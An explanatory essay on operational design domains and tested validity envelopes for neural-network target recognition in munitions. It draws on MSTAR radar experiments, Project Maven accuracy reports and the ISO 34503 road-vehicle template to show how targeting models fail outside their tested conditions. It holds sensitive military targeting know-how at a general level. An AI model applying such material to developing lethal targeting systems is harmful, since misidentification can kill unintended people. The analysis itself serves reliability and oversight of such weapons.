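# Operational design domains and validity envelopes for learned targeting models

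## What an operational design domain is and why weapons might need one

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer might limit a self-driving feature to dry motorways in daylight. Weapons developers could set similar limits for automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data, today usually with a trained neural network. Such a network recognises targets reliably only in conditions like those in which its developers trained and tested it. A missile or drone may meet other conditions, where a mistake can cause an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. Writing the conditions down tells testers where the system must work and gives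 commanders limits they can put into orders. It is less clear whether a weapon would still be useful if its limits were narrow enough for testers to prove that it works within them.

### From labelled images to a confidence score

ATR is older than today's neural networks. *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016) traces the term to an American night-targeting programme of the early 1980s. It describes the usual system as a chain in which a quick detector discards obvious background, a filter rejects objects that are not targets, and a classifier labels whatever is left. The chain has lasted, but *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a long shift in classifiers from physical models and hand-designed features towards features that networks learn from data.

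An invented example, the example seeker, shows how the learning works (all its figures are invented too). It is a thermal camera in the nose of a munition, with a model that recognises three types of armoured vehicle: a tank, an infantry fighting vehicle and a self-propelled gun. Its developers collect thousands of thermal images and label each one with the vehicle in it. For every image the network produces three raw scores, one per type, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores $z$ into shares $p$ that add up to one:

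$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%. During training, a program adjusts the network's internal weights to slightly increase the share for the correct type. After many passes through the images, the developers freeze the weights. In flight, the detector cuts out a warm patch of the picture and the network runs the same arithmetic on it. The type with the largest share is the classification, and that share is the confidence score.

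This arithmetic doesn't measure whether the patch resembles the training images. The shares have to add up to one, so if a tractor with a hot engine gets past the filter, the formula still divides the total among tank, fighting vehicle and gun, and may well give tank 84%. Developers can add a fourth output for "none of these", but the network learns that output, too, only from the examples somebody thought to collect.

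A score of 84% is trustworthy if about 84% of the reports with that score turn out to be real targets, and the same rule applies to any other score. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a set of test problems from the US Air Force Research Laboratory by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, gives this usual standard, which engineers call calibration. They can check it only on images whose contents they already know.

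### What a test score covers

Developers hold some labelled images back from training, and the fraction of these that the model classifies correctly is its test score. The score is an average over whatever mix of conditions those images happen to contain. If a share $w_c$ of the test images comes from condition $c$, and the model's accuracy there is $a_c$, then

$$\text{test score} = \sum_c w_c\, a_c$$

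Suppose the example seeker is right 96% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in haze, and nine in ten test images show clear air while the rest show haze. Its test score is 92.4%. In a month when seven in ten images are hazy, the unchanged model scores 70.8%. If the test set contained no images of snow, the score provides no estimate of accuracy in snow.

The mix of objects also affects what share of the seeker's flags are correct, even when each image is as easy to classify as before. Suppose the seeker flags 90% of the armoured vehicles it passes over and wrongly flags 5% of other warm objects. In a test where half the objects are armoured vehicles, about 95% of its flags are correct. Over a road where one warm object in twenty is an armoured vehicle, fewer than half are correct. Wise and colleagues therefore include the prior probability of targets among the conditions testers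 should control.

Any use of a test score beyond the test itself assumes that training, test and operational data all come from the same statistical distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Using a vision model at night after training it on daytime images breaks the assumption, because the brightness and contrast of the inputs change even though the objects' correct labels stay the same. The problem is familiar in the ATR field. Wise and colleagues called unrepresentative training data a fundamental problem for almost any trained classifier, and Gray (2023), in *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase*, made "domain mismatch" a separate agenda item in a briefing about recognition for air-launched munitions.

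### What the ODD does in automated driving

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2018), by SAE International, the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation. An ODD is the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent. ASAM, an association that writes data standards for vehicle development, quotes the same wording from the 2021 edition. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

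An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions a system is designed to operate in. A developer can write one before anyone has run a test, so the ODD alone is a statement of intent. It becomes useful because other work depends on it.

Hodge and colleagues point out that developers make safety claims for a defined operational design domain (ODD), and that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside it. Guidance from the University of York adds that a developer who cannot show enough safety within the defined conditions may have to restrict them further. Testers also use the ODD. ASAM wants a machine-readable description so that a test engineer can determine whether a scenario lies inside the domain and how much of the domain the tests have covered. When the system is in use, reaching the boundary triggers an action. ISO and SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to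 driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that needs a human driver to take over when the traffic clears. A driverless vehicle has to bring itself to a stable stop instead.

Regulators have built on the same idea. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules rest on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The law firm Sidley explains in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the draft rules tied this argument to the system's intended scope and required manufacturers to describe the ODD.

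Experience on the road also gives some reason for caution. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, studied Europe's 2022 approval rules and concluded that approval never settles the risks. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after the cars are on sale. Car makers can work this way because their fleets drive every day and send back data. Most munitions sit in storage, and the first large body of data on their real use comes from a war, so their limits have to be based more on earlier testing. Operational design domains are also harder to apply to weapons because a munition in flight cannot pull over, and the enemy has every reason to push it outside its limits with smoke or camouflage.

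### The conditions it meets, the conditions it was built for, and the conditions it has passed

ASAM warns against confusing the ODD with the operational domain, which is the world as it is. Weapons need a third concept, because an ODD records what the developers intended and a commander also needs to know what testers found. This is the validity envelope, the part of the ODD in which tests have shown that the model meets a stated standard. For the example seeker, we will use a standard of 90% correct classification.

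| | Conditions it may meet | ODD | Validity envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range to target | Any range at which the camera picks up a warm object | 0.5 to 4 km | 0.5 to 3 km in clear air, 0.5 to 2 km in haze |
| Air | Clear, haze, fog, rain, smoke | Clear or haze | Clear or haze |
| Ground | Farmland, scrub, forest, towns, snow | Farmland or scrub | Farmland |
| Time | Day or night | Day or night | Day or night |

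A tank on farmland 2 km away in clear air is inside both the ODD and the envelope. At 3.5 km it is still inside the ODD, because the developers built the seeker for that range, but it is outside the envelope, because no test has shown that the seeker meets its standard there. A tank on snow is outside the ODD. If a sales brochure quotes the ODD limits in the middle column as if they were the envelope limits in the right-hand column, it claims performance that nobody has demonstrated.

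The limit in the range row depends on visibility. The seeker met its standard at 3 km in clear air and at 2 km in haze, but not at 3 km in haze, so that combination is outside the envelope. Because a separate limit for each condition can misdescribe the envelope, testers describe it as a set of test cells. Each cell is one combination of condition values, such as long range, haze and farmland.

The validity envelope also differs from what the model has learned. Nobody can observe the learned region directly, and the envelope is what testers have established about it. Hodge and colleagues draw the ODD inside the whole world and lay over it the region that the model covers, which leaves part of the ODD uncovered and has holes of its own. Their example is a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training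 images is inside, but the detector may never have learned it. The envelope can be too small where testers ran few tests, and too large where they averaged results across an area that contains a hole.

### The radar programme that came first

Automatic target recognition (ATR) researchers were working on this problem well before they encountered the car industry's definition. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon's research agency funded Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR), a programme to recognise ground vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which a radar builds from echoes it collects along its flight path. A small change in a vehicle's pose or fittings can greatly alter its appearance in these images.

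In *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995) wrote that they had struggled to name the things that determine what an image looks like. They settled on "factors" and sorted them into those that are known, such as the radar's downward viewing angle, those the system tries to determine, such as the type of target, and those it doesn't try to determine, such as dents. This sorting is still useful for setting limits on a weapon, because a weapon can enforce a limit on a factor, such as range, only if it can measure that factor.

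In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) then set out the conditions that the programme would test against, including the radar's viewing angles, turned turrets and other moving parts, differences in equipment, partial concealment, and variation between vehicles of the same class. They justified the list by contrasting two methods. MSTAR compared radar images with predictions from physical models, which its software could adjust to a new situation. Systems that match against measured examples, they wrote, are confined to the situations in their reference data. That warning now applies to most of the field, because today's neural networks also learn from examples.

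In this field, operating conditions are the states of sensor, target and environment that affect recognition. El-Darymli and colleagues explain that researchers call conditions standard when they are the same as in training or very close to it, and extended when they differ. In a planned test, researchers introduce the difference deliberately and know what it is. The labels depend on the training set, so a viewing angle of 30 degrees is extended for a model trained at 17 degrees but standard for one trained at 30.

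The test conditions that researchers call "standard" can be very narrow. In the usual test on the public MSTAR radar images, which *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) also uses, researchers train a model on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15. According to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), the vehicles' serial numbers and configurations are also the same in both sets, so the test images mostly show the same individual vehicles from a slightly different angle.

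Wise and colleagues sorted the conditions in the public data into target, sensing and environment. The target group is detailed, covering different versions, turned turrets, open hatches and added fuel barrels. The environment group is nearly empty for the target images, since it only separates those collected in Alabama in 1995 from those collected in Florida in 1996. Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007) noted in *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment* that the entries also change with the sensor, whether optical, infrared or radar. Sun-warmed ground, for instance, strongly affects the example seeker's thermal camera but barely affects a radar.

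MSTAR's extended conditions challenged developers by testing how far conditions could change before recognition failed. An operational design domain (ODD) adds a limit on when a system should be used, which the extended conditions did not set by themselves. The field of automatic target recognition (ATR) supplies a better list of the conditions to vary.

### Who needs what from the envelope

*Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1997) describes a long-standing difficulty in producing test results that are meaningful to programme managers, users and developers alike. Test results for a fielded weapon have at least five such groups of readers.

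The developer needs the intended envelope early, as a requirement, because it determines which images to collect. A weapon's developer also needs clear criteria for detecting, while the system is running, that it is leaving its ODD, as does the development engineer in ASAM's list of users. The tester needs boundaries sharp enough to decide whether a trial counts, and some independence from the people who built the model. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) describes the significant resources that MSTAR put into regular independent evaluations.

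The official who approves the weapon accepts the remaining risk. As well as a list of conditions, that person needs to know how well the model performs in each part of the envelope, how much testing supports each performance figure, and which version of the software was tested.

A commander needs to know whether the weather, terrain and road traffic for a given attack fall within the weapon's limits, and what the weapon will do if those conditions change after launch. An operator has less time, and needs a few conditions to check and a clear instruction for when one of them fails. Car makers faced a milder form of this problem. Mobility Engineering's *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD* describes a 2020 industry effort to standardise the terms used to define an operational design domain (ODD), partly so that users would not expect more than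 the system can do.

These needs conflict. Testers want many narrowly defined cells, but an operator can use perhaps four or five limits. Somebody has to translate the cells into limits, and the translation can lose what the tests found. If the example seeker's launch card lists "haze permitted" and "maximum range 3 km" as separate lines, an operator who obeys both can fire at 3 km in haze, the combination in which the seeker fell short.

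## How targeting models fail outside the conditions they were tested in

The example seeker and its trouble with haze at 3 km are fictional, but engineers have measured similar failures in real recognition software since the 1990s. Most of the detailed public figures come from radar images of parked vehicles. The losses range from moderate to nearly total. One system was about 14 percentage points less accurate on a tank with fuel drums on the back than on a similar tank without them, and networks trained only on simulated images did little better than guessing on real ones. The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors, because a weapon that labels a friendly truck as a tank may kill the people inside, whereas one that overlooks a tank has failed at its task.

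### The 1997 radar tests

Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, tested recognition software on images from MSTAR, the Pentagon's radar programme. The software was not a neural network, but it depended on examples in much the same way. It stored 72 templates for each of ten vehicles, one for every five degrees of a full circle, and each template was an average radar image of the vehicle from that direction. To classify a new image $x$, it computed the mean squared error against every template $t$ over the $N$ pixels,

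$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - t_i)^2$$

and chose the vehicle type with the smallest error. If nothing matched well, it labelled the object "unknown".

The team then tried eight vehicles that had not been used to build the templates. Six were other examples of three types the software had templates for: the Soviet-designed BMP2 fighting vehicle and T72 tank, and the American M2 fighting vehicle. The other two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were types it had no templates for, so it should have labelled them "unknown". The same radar imaged all the vehicles at the same Alabama site in autumn 1995, so this was a mild test.

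At 0.3-metre image resolution, the software was right 93.9% of the time. It rejected the T72 with fuel drums as "unknown" in 39 of 255 images, but rejected only 4 of 251 images of another T72, which lacked the side skirts of the tank in the templates. Both differences are visible on the outside of the tank, and it would have been hard to predict that the fuel drums would matter so much more than the missing skirts.

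Novak and colleagues repeated the test at coarser resolutions, and the overall score fell to 84.1% at 0.5 metres and 45.4% at 1 metre. Their published counts also make it possible to separate the errors by kind:

| Resolution | Familiar type, correct label | Familiar type, label of another type | Familiar type, rejected as unknown | Unfamiliar vehicle, label of a known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
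| 0.3 m | 96% | under 1% | 4% | 12% |
| 0.5 m | 92% | 5% | 3% | 39% |
| 1.0 m | 47% | 47% | 5% | 61% |

The share of real targets that the software rejected barely changed when the images were coarse. Nearly all the added errors were wrong labels, so a tester who counted only rejected targets would have concluded that coarse images were fine.

Some of these wrong labels would be very serious in a weapon. The software never labelled an American M2 as a T72 at 0.3 metres, but it did so in 43 of 511 images at 1 metre. It labelled the Humvee as one of the Soviet-designed types in 18 of 244 images at the finest resolution and in 59 at the coarsest. The effect of a wrong label depends on the orders. If a commander has authorised attacks only on T72s, the weapon would attack an M2 labelled as a T72 and miss a T72 labelled as an M2. Developers can reduce false identifications by requiring a closer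 match before the software names a type, but the software then misses more real targets. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how they balanced the two errors.

Testers cannot always study conditions one at a time and add up the losses. This would have worked quite well for the fuel drums, because the loss from them was about 14 points at both the finest and the coarsest resolution. It would have failed for the unfamiliar vehicles, because going from 0.3 to 0.5 metres raised the share of images with a false label from 23% to 75% for the Humvee but only from 2% to 5% for the M35.

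The team rebuilt the templates to match each resolution, so the drop in accuracy shows how much information the coarser images had lost. A weapon with fine templates and an unexpectedly coarse image would probably do worse. When the team sharpened the same 1-metre radar data with a different image-forming method, and rebuilt the templates to match, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 73.4%. An update to either the image processing or the classifier can therefore make a test result out of date.

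### Two accounts from the US military

Two press reports supply the best-known figures on military systems, and both need careful reading.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) reports remarks about an experimental program by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first used data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile from an angle. When it received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

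The model was right 25% of the time in the new conditions, while its own confidence was 90%, so the two figures don't show a drop in accuracy. The article reports that the program performed well in the original conditions but gives no measured accuracy for them. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so readers can't tell from the article which change caused the errors. The dataset in *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) allows a cleaner test. One scenario trains on radar images taken at 26 degrees and tests at 31, 37 and 45 degrees, and another changes the collection date while keeping the angle fixed.

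Simpson's account is still good evidence of poor calibration. A network that divides its confidence among the types it was trained on can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and in this case confidence exceeded accuracy by about 65 points. An operator told to trust any output above 80% confidence would probably have trusted most of the errors.

The other report concerns Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video and later expanded into a targeting system. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of a February 2024 Bloomberg article, in which the software identifies a decommissioned tank in satellite images during a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* gives the article's accuracy figures.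 Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow.

Snow reportedly cuts Maven's ordinary accuracy by about half, but the comparison doesn't include the number of images or a score for soldiers in snow. If snow also makes tanks much harder for people to recognise, part of the drop is due to the difficulty of the images and would remain even with better training data.

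Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has since written a book about Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that algorithms good enough for desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. Detection scores there dropped to between 10% and 30%.

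They recovered once the military had collected new satellite images and the suppliers had retrained the algorithms, although Manson doesn't say how far. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The failure could be repaired, so the Ukrainian case is less damning for the technology than the percentages alone suggest, but it is more worrying for anyone planning to use such a system in the first days of a war, before those images exist.

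None of these accounts distinguishes tanks that Maven missed from other objects that it labeled as tanks. An analyst who checks every suggestion loses some time to a false label, but a munition that acts on its own classification could destroy the wrong vehicle because of the same error.

### Training on simulated images

Real radar images of foreign military vehicles are scarce and expensive, so developers would like to train on simulated ones. US Air Force researchers built the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) dataset to study this approach. It pairs measured MSTAR images of ten vehicle types with simulations that copy the vehicle's configuration and the radar's settings. Because the pairs match so closely, a drop in accuracy from simulated to measured images mostly reflects errors in the simulation, such as ground that looks more benign than it does in the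 measured images.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained a standard image network 50 times on 806 of the simulated images, changing only the random starting weights. On measured images from a similar angle, the 50 networks scored between 11% and 26%. Random guessing among the ten types would score 10%.

They then added random noise to every training image. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.2 on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1, which made the vehicles hard to see. Accuracy on the measured images rose to between 73% and 92%. Rainey and colleagues suggest that the noise made the networks rely less on the background and on individual pixel values.

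The improvement is real, but the figure is somewhat inflated because the team picked the noise level that worked best on those same measured images. The average was 79% across the wider set of measured images, which included some from slightly lower angles. A developer who had only simulations could not tune the noise level this way, so a small set of real images might be very useful even to someone who trains entirely on simulated ones, because it shows which training recipe works on real images.

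The team also tested the networks on measured images taken from an elevation of about 30 degrees, roughly twice the training angle. Average accuracy fell to 54%, and individual networks ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%. The test used only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the average is rough, and the spread is more informative. Two of the networks had scored 80% and 81% on the measured images from lower angles, which would look like a tie in an ordinary evaluation. At 30 degrees, one classified 77 of the 114 images correctly and the other classified 51.

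Those two networks had the same design, training images and noise level. A good score inside the tested conditions therefore doesn't show how a network will behave outside them, and results for one trained copy may not hold for another. For this purpose, a model retrained with the same method and data is a different model.

### Angle and background

Radar recognition is so sensitive to angle because of speckle, the small bright and dark spots that cover a radar image. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, explains that speckle forms when echoes from neighbouring surfaces interfere with each other. Changing the radar beam's angle by a few degrees leaves the vehicle's outline almost the same but significantly alters the speckle. Larger changes also alter the outline and the shadow.

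Developers can't image a vehicle from every angle, so they must choose which angles to cover with a limited number of images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks were trained on 14 different sets of angles, with the amount of training data held fixed, and tested at every angle left out. Accuracy depended on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle, and the number of training angles made no difference. So a supplier who advertises images from many angles may still have left a wide gap between two of them.

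The same work examined how much networks learn from the ground around a vehicle. Deep networks now score about 99% on the standard MSTAR test, but the radar clutter around each vehicle helps to identify its type. The example seeker could also learn to rely on the background. If its developers had filmed every tank on wet grass and every self-propelled gun on gravel, the network could do well on held-back images by telling grass from gravel.

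To measure the effect, the researchers removed the vehicle from each picture in ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images with more varied scenes. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 63.3% of the time. So the newer benchmark has the problem too, and a high score on it may depend a good deal on the background.

ATRNet-STAR also includes a harder test, in which networks train on simple scenes and are tested on cluttered ones. Accuracy there is very low, and ATRNet-STAR suggests background interference as a possible cause. Removing the background raised accuracy by only 8 points, which suggests that clutter also hurts recognition in other ways, perhaps by changing the echoes from the vehicle itself.

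Using a larger model did not solve the problem of a change in scene. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network that learns general features from a large collection of images, here radar images, before developers adapt it to a task. It depended on the background more than a comparison network first trained on ordinary photographs. This is only one model on one benchmark, but it is recent evidence against assuming that more pretraining will make operating limits unnecessary.

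### Slope or cliff

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reports experiments in which model accuracy declined smoothly as the inputs moved away from the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to the decline in people. Engineers often call targeting models brittle, which suggests that they work well up to some limit and then break, but Lohn disputes both parts of that description.

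The margin an envelope needs depends on whether accuracy falls gradually or abruptly as conditions move away from those tested. If accuracy falls gradually, the boundary is the point where it drops below the chosen standard, and a small overshoot does little harm. An abrupt fall calls for a generous margin, because even a small overshoot could ruin the result.

The radar evidence is compatible with both gradual and abrupt failure, depending on what changes. Range, haze and viewing angle vary continuously, and the finding about the nearest training angle fits a gradual decline. A new sensor, an unfamiliar vehicle type or a switch from simulated to real images is a discrete change. Some of the worst figures come from such changes: 11% to 26% for the networks trained on clean simulations, and about 25% for the Air Force program. A safety margin can protect against slightly too much haze, but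 it is hard to see how to define one for a type of truck that was not in the training data.

Lohn also objects that these models are not very reliable even inside their limits. The best image classifiers of 2020 failed more than once in 100 uses on images much like their training data. In the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the weakest level for equipment in occasional use corresponds to roughly one failure in ten uses. The example seeker's standard of 90% correct classification would only just meet that level. Lohn notes that a system can be safer than its parts, for instance if a person can intervene. That may not be possible after a munition has been launched.

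### From public images to fielded weapons

Public datasets are easier than a battlefield in several ways. In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, Milligan (2026) notes that each MSTAR picture shows one centred vehicle with little around it, and recommends the dataset for developing and debugging models rather than for judging whether they are ready for use. The recommendation is sound, but Milligan's demonstration of the problem, a fall from 93% to 41% on ATRNet-STAR, is not dependable. The two scores measure different tasks, because the second test includes four vehicle types that are missing from the results of the first.

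Researchers also know the public test images in advance and have spent decades improving their methods on them, which pushes scores up. But a weapons developer may have better sensors, secret images of the actual targets, and several looks at each one. Public figures could therefore be too high or too low for a given weapon, and outsiders usually can't tell which, because militaries keep most results secret. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that Maven's software had supported American operations against Iran and Venezuela in the first half of the year, yet the public percentages come from much earlier versions.

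More data has not solved the problem inside the programme either. Manson told The Wire China that the US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, and eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy was still disappointing. Some of the vessels carrying the software have only one camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

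The list of failure modes is the part of the public work that carries over best. Testers can use it to decide what the weapon should face, including unfamiliar vehicles, modified versions of familiar ones, new backgrounds and updated image processing. They have to measure the size of each drop in performance with the weapon's own sensor. Radar speckle is irrelevant to a thermal camera like the example seeker's, but a tank that has stood overnight with a cold engine could be a serious problem.

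## Choosing which conditions to specify

Snow, fuel drums, a steeper viewing angle and an unfamiliar type of truck can each make a recognition system fail. An ODD can't list every such condition, so its writers have to choose which ones to name, how finely to divide them and how to treat the rest. The car industry's template covers weather in a way that suits a weapon fairly well, but most of its detail concerns roads, and it has no categories for decoys or for distinguishing a tank from a tractor. The hardest conditions to handle are those that nobody can check before the weapon attacks, because the weapon may still encounter them even if the ODD excludes them.

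### The template from the car industry

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023), is the international standard for describing an ODD. Khastgir (2020) set out the earlier British specification, PAS 1883, in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. BSI, the British standards body, has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a free guide to the international standard, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* (BSI, 2025). According to its scope statement, the guide gives detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain that vary over time and distance, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

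ISO 34503 sorts conditions into three branches. Scenery is fixed features, such as roads, bridges and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are things that move, including other traffic and the automated vehicle itself. Each branch divides into attributes and sub-attributes, and the writer must give an objective measurement for every attribute. Users may add attributes where the list doesn't describe their environment, so a weapons developer can adapt it.

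Under the standard, a statement can include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another condition. Khastgir's sample uses "we allow" and "we do not allow", with an exception that rules out motorways in rain. Khastgir also offers a checklist, which is easier to fill in but may miss such an exception. The example seeker's launch card had this fault when it listed "haze permitted" and "maximum range 3 km" on separate lines.

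A specification also needs a rule for whatever it leaves unmentioned. ASAM's OpenODD format offers two, as Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*. In restrictive mode, anything unmentioned is outside the domain, and in permissive mode it is inside. Felske and colleagues recommend making the specification restrictive as a whole, but including every variety of any attribute it mentions unless the writer narrows it. ISO has a similar rule for broad terms. A developer whose vehicle can cope only with light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, has to state that limit, because "rain" alone would include a downpour.

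A weapon's specification should be restrictive overall, because a permissive one would allow attacks in every condition its developers forgot to exclude. Even in a restrictive specification, a broad term can allow too much. "Farmland", for example, includes snowy fields and rice paddies. In a hypothetical tractor example, Felske and colleagues didn't notice that their draft allowed snow until they compared it with a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses a white field. The example seeker's ODD has the same weakness. It allows "day or night", which includes the periods around dawn and dusk when a parked vehicle and the ground can reach the same temperature, leaving very little contrast for a thermal camera.

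### What carries over to a weapon

| Branch of ISO 34503 | Keep | Replace | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Defined zones, buildings, vegetation | Roads, junctions and signs, with terrain and ground cover | Camouflage and other concealment |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, snow, dust, smoke, light | Visibility to the human eye, with visibility to the weapon's sensor | Jamming |
| Dynamic elements | Speed of the vehicle itself | Traffic, with targets and other objects | Target variants, battle damage, decoys, civilians, viewing angle |
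| None | | | State of the sensor |

Weather needs the least work, though more than it appears to. Khastgir asks writers to state the period and area over which a rainfall figure was averaged, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. A planner may have only an average for a square several kilometres wide, while the munition's sensor is operating through a single heavy shower. Khastgir's brightness thresholds, above 2,000 lux for day and below 1 lux for night, are of little use for a thermal camera. The entries for the sun's height and cloud are still useful because both affect how warm the ground gets.

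Visibility needs a new definition. Khastgir warns that the term applies directly only to sensors that use the same wavelengths as human eyes. The usual measure is the meteorological optical range, the length of air that reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If that length is $V$, the share of light that survives a path of length $R$ is

$$s = 0.05^{R/V}$$

When visibility is 10 km, about 55% of the light survives a 2 km path and 41% survives a 3 km path. When visibility is 5 km, the shares are about 30% and 17%. Haze therefore removes a larger share of the light at long range, so there is good reason to make the range limit depend on visibility. These figures hold only for visible light. The same air may block much more or much less thermal radiation, depending on the size and composition of the particles, so the example seeker's developers have to measure the loss in their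 own camera's band.

Jamming fits under radio connections, where Khastgir already suggests recording interference, for example from roadside transmitters. Jamming may not affect a thermal image, but it can still undermine the specification, because a munition without a reliable position can't locate the field below it on the map where a planner marked farmland.

The scenery branch needs the most replacement, since ISO fills it with lanes, kerbs, signs and types of roundabout. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, found this gap while developing a drone's perception system. They added landscapes such as forest, desert, coast and mountains, along with natural and man-made interference. They also added the attitude of the horizon in the camera's image, which changes as the aircraft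 rolls and pitches. Viewing angle is one of the main conditions for a munition, though car makers can largely ignore it because a road vehicle's camera sits at a nearly fixed height and tilt.

The developers' landscape list is a sensible start, but it groups places by what people call them, while a recognition network responds to how the ground appears in its sensor data. In a thermal image, a ploughed field may differ more from a field of tall maize than from open scrub. The developers should therefore run a pilot test to check whether their categories separate backgrounds that affect the model differently.

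Dynamic elements need a different kind of change. An automated car has to avoid other vehicles whatever their make, so its specification can treat them mostly as traffic, but a weapon has to tell them apart. The MSTAR radar programme's list of vehicle variations, such as turned turrets and fuel barrels, covers much of what a branch for targets needs. That branch should also include battle damage, because Maven had trouble with wrecked tanks in Ukraine.

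The specification needs just as much detail about objects that are not targets. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues for using ODDs with AI systems in general, and criticises developers who treat a system as safe because it does what they intended. Khlaaf argues that safety concerns the harm a system may do even while it meets its requirements. A seeker could recognise every tank in every listed condition and still flag one bus in ten as a target. If the specification describes only tanks, testers have no instruction to include buses.

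### What farming, mining and aviation changed

Farm machines alter their surroundings as they work, so Felske and colleagues added a "process" category to the road template. Each entry records a starting state, the event that changes it and the resulting state. For instance, a harvester cuts a crop from 70 centimetres to 20. Attacks also change their surroundings. If several munitions strike a column of vehicles in succession, the later ones arrive over smoke, fires and wrecks, and a specification that describes only the scene before the first strike may not cover those conditions.

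The tractor specification in the same work excludes people two metres tall or more, because the imagined software could classify them as trees. This exclusion makes the specification consistent with the software's abilities, but it wouldn't protect anyone in practice, because the farmer can't keep tall people out of the countryside and software that mistakes a person for a tree can't detect that the exclusion applies. In a second example, about harvesting wheat, Felske and colleagues reason that nobody can effectively prevent people from entering the field, so they include people in the domain, which means developers have to show that the machine can handle them.

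A weapons developer must decide whether to exclude civilian vehicles from the domain. "No civilian traffic" is an enforceable limit if somebody watches the road and can call off the attack. Without that observer, the developer should include tractors, lorries and buses in the domain as objects that the seeker must reject.

One way to find the attributes that matter comes from mining. Felske and colleagues describe an industry requirement for collision-avoidance systems that identifies unwanted events, such as a vehicle striking a person, and links them to dust, lighting, terrain and the state of the vehicle. People specifying a weapon could start from an attack on a bus and ask what would make a bus look like an infantry fighting vehicle. They might arrive at long range, a steep angle or a load on the roof. A list that began with the weather could easily miss the roof load.

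Work in aviation adds the condition of the machine itself, which ISO leaves to an annex. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts conditions into environmental, operational and system-health parameters. The system-health parameters specify whether a function has to keep working with worn parts or a failed sensor. For the example seeker, they would cover a dirty lens, dead pixels and a camera that has drifted since its last adjustment.

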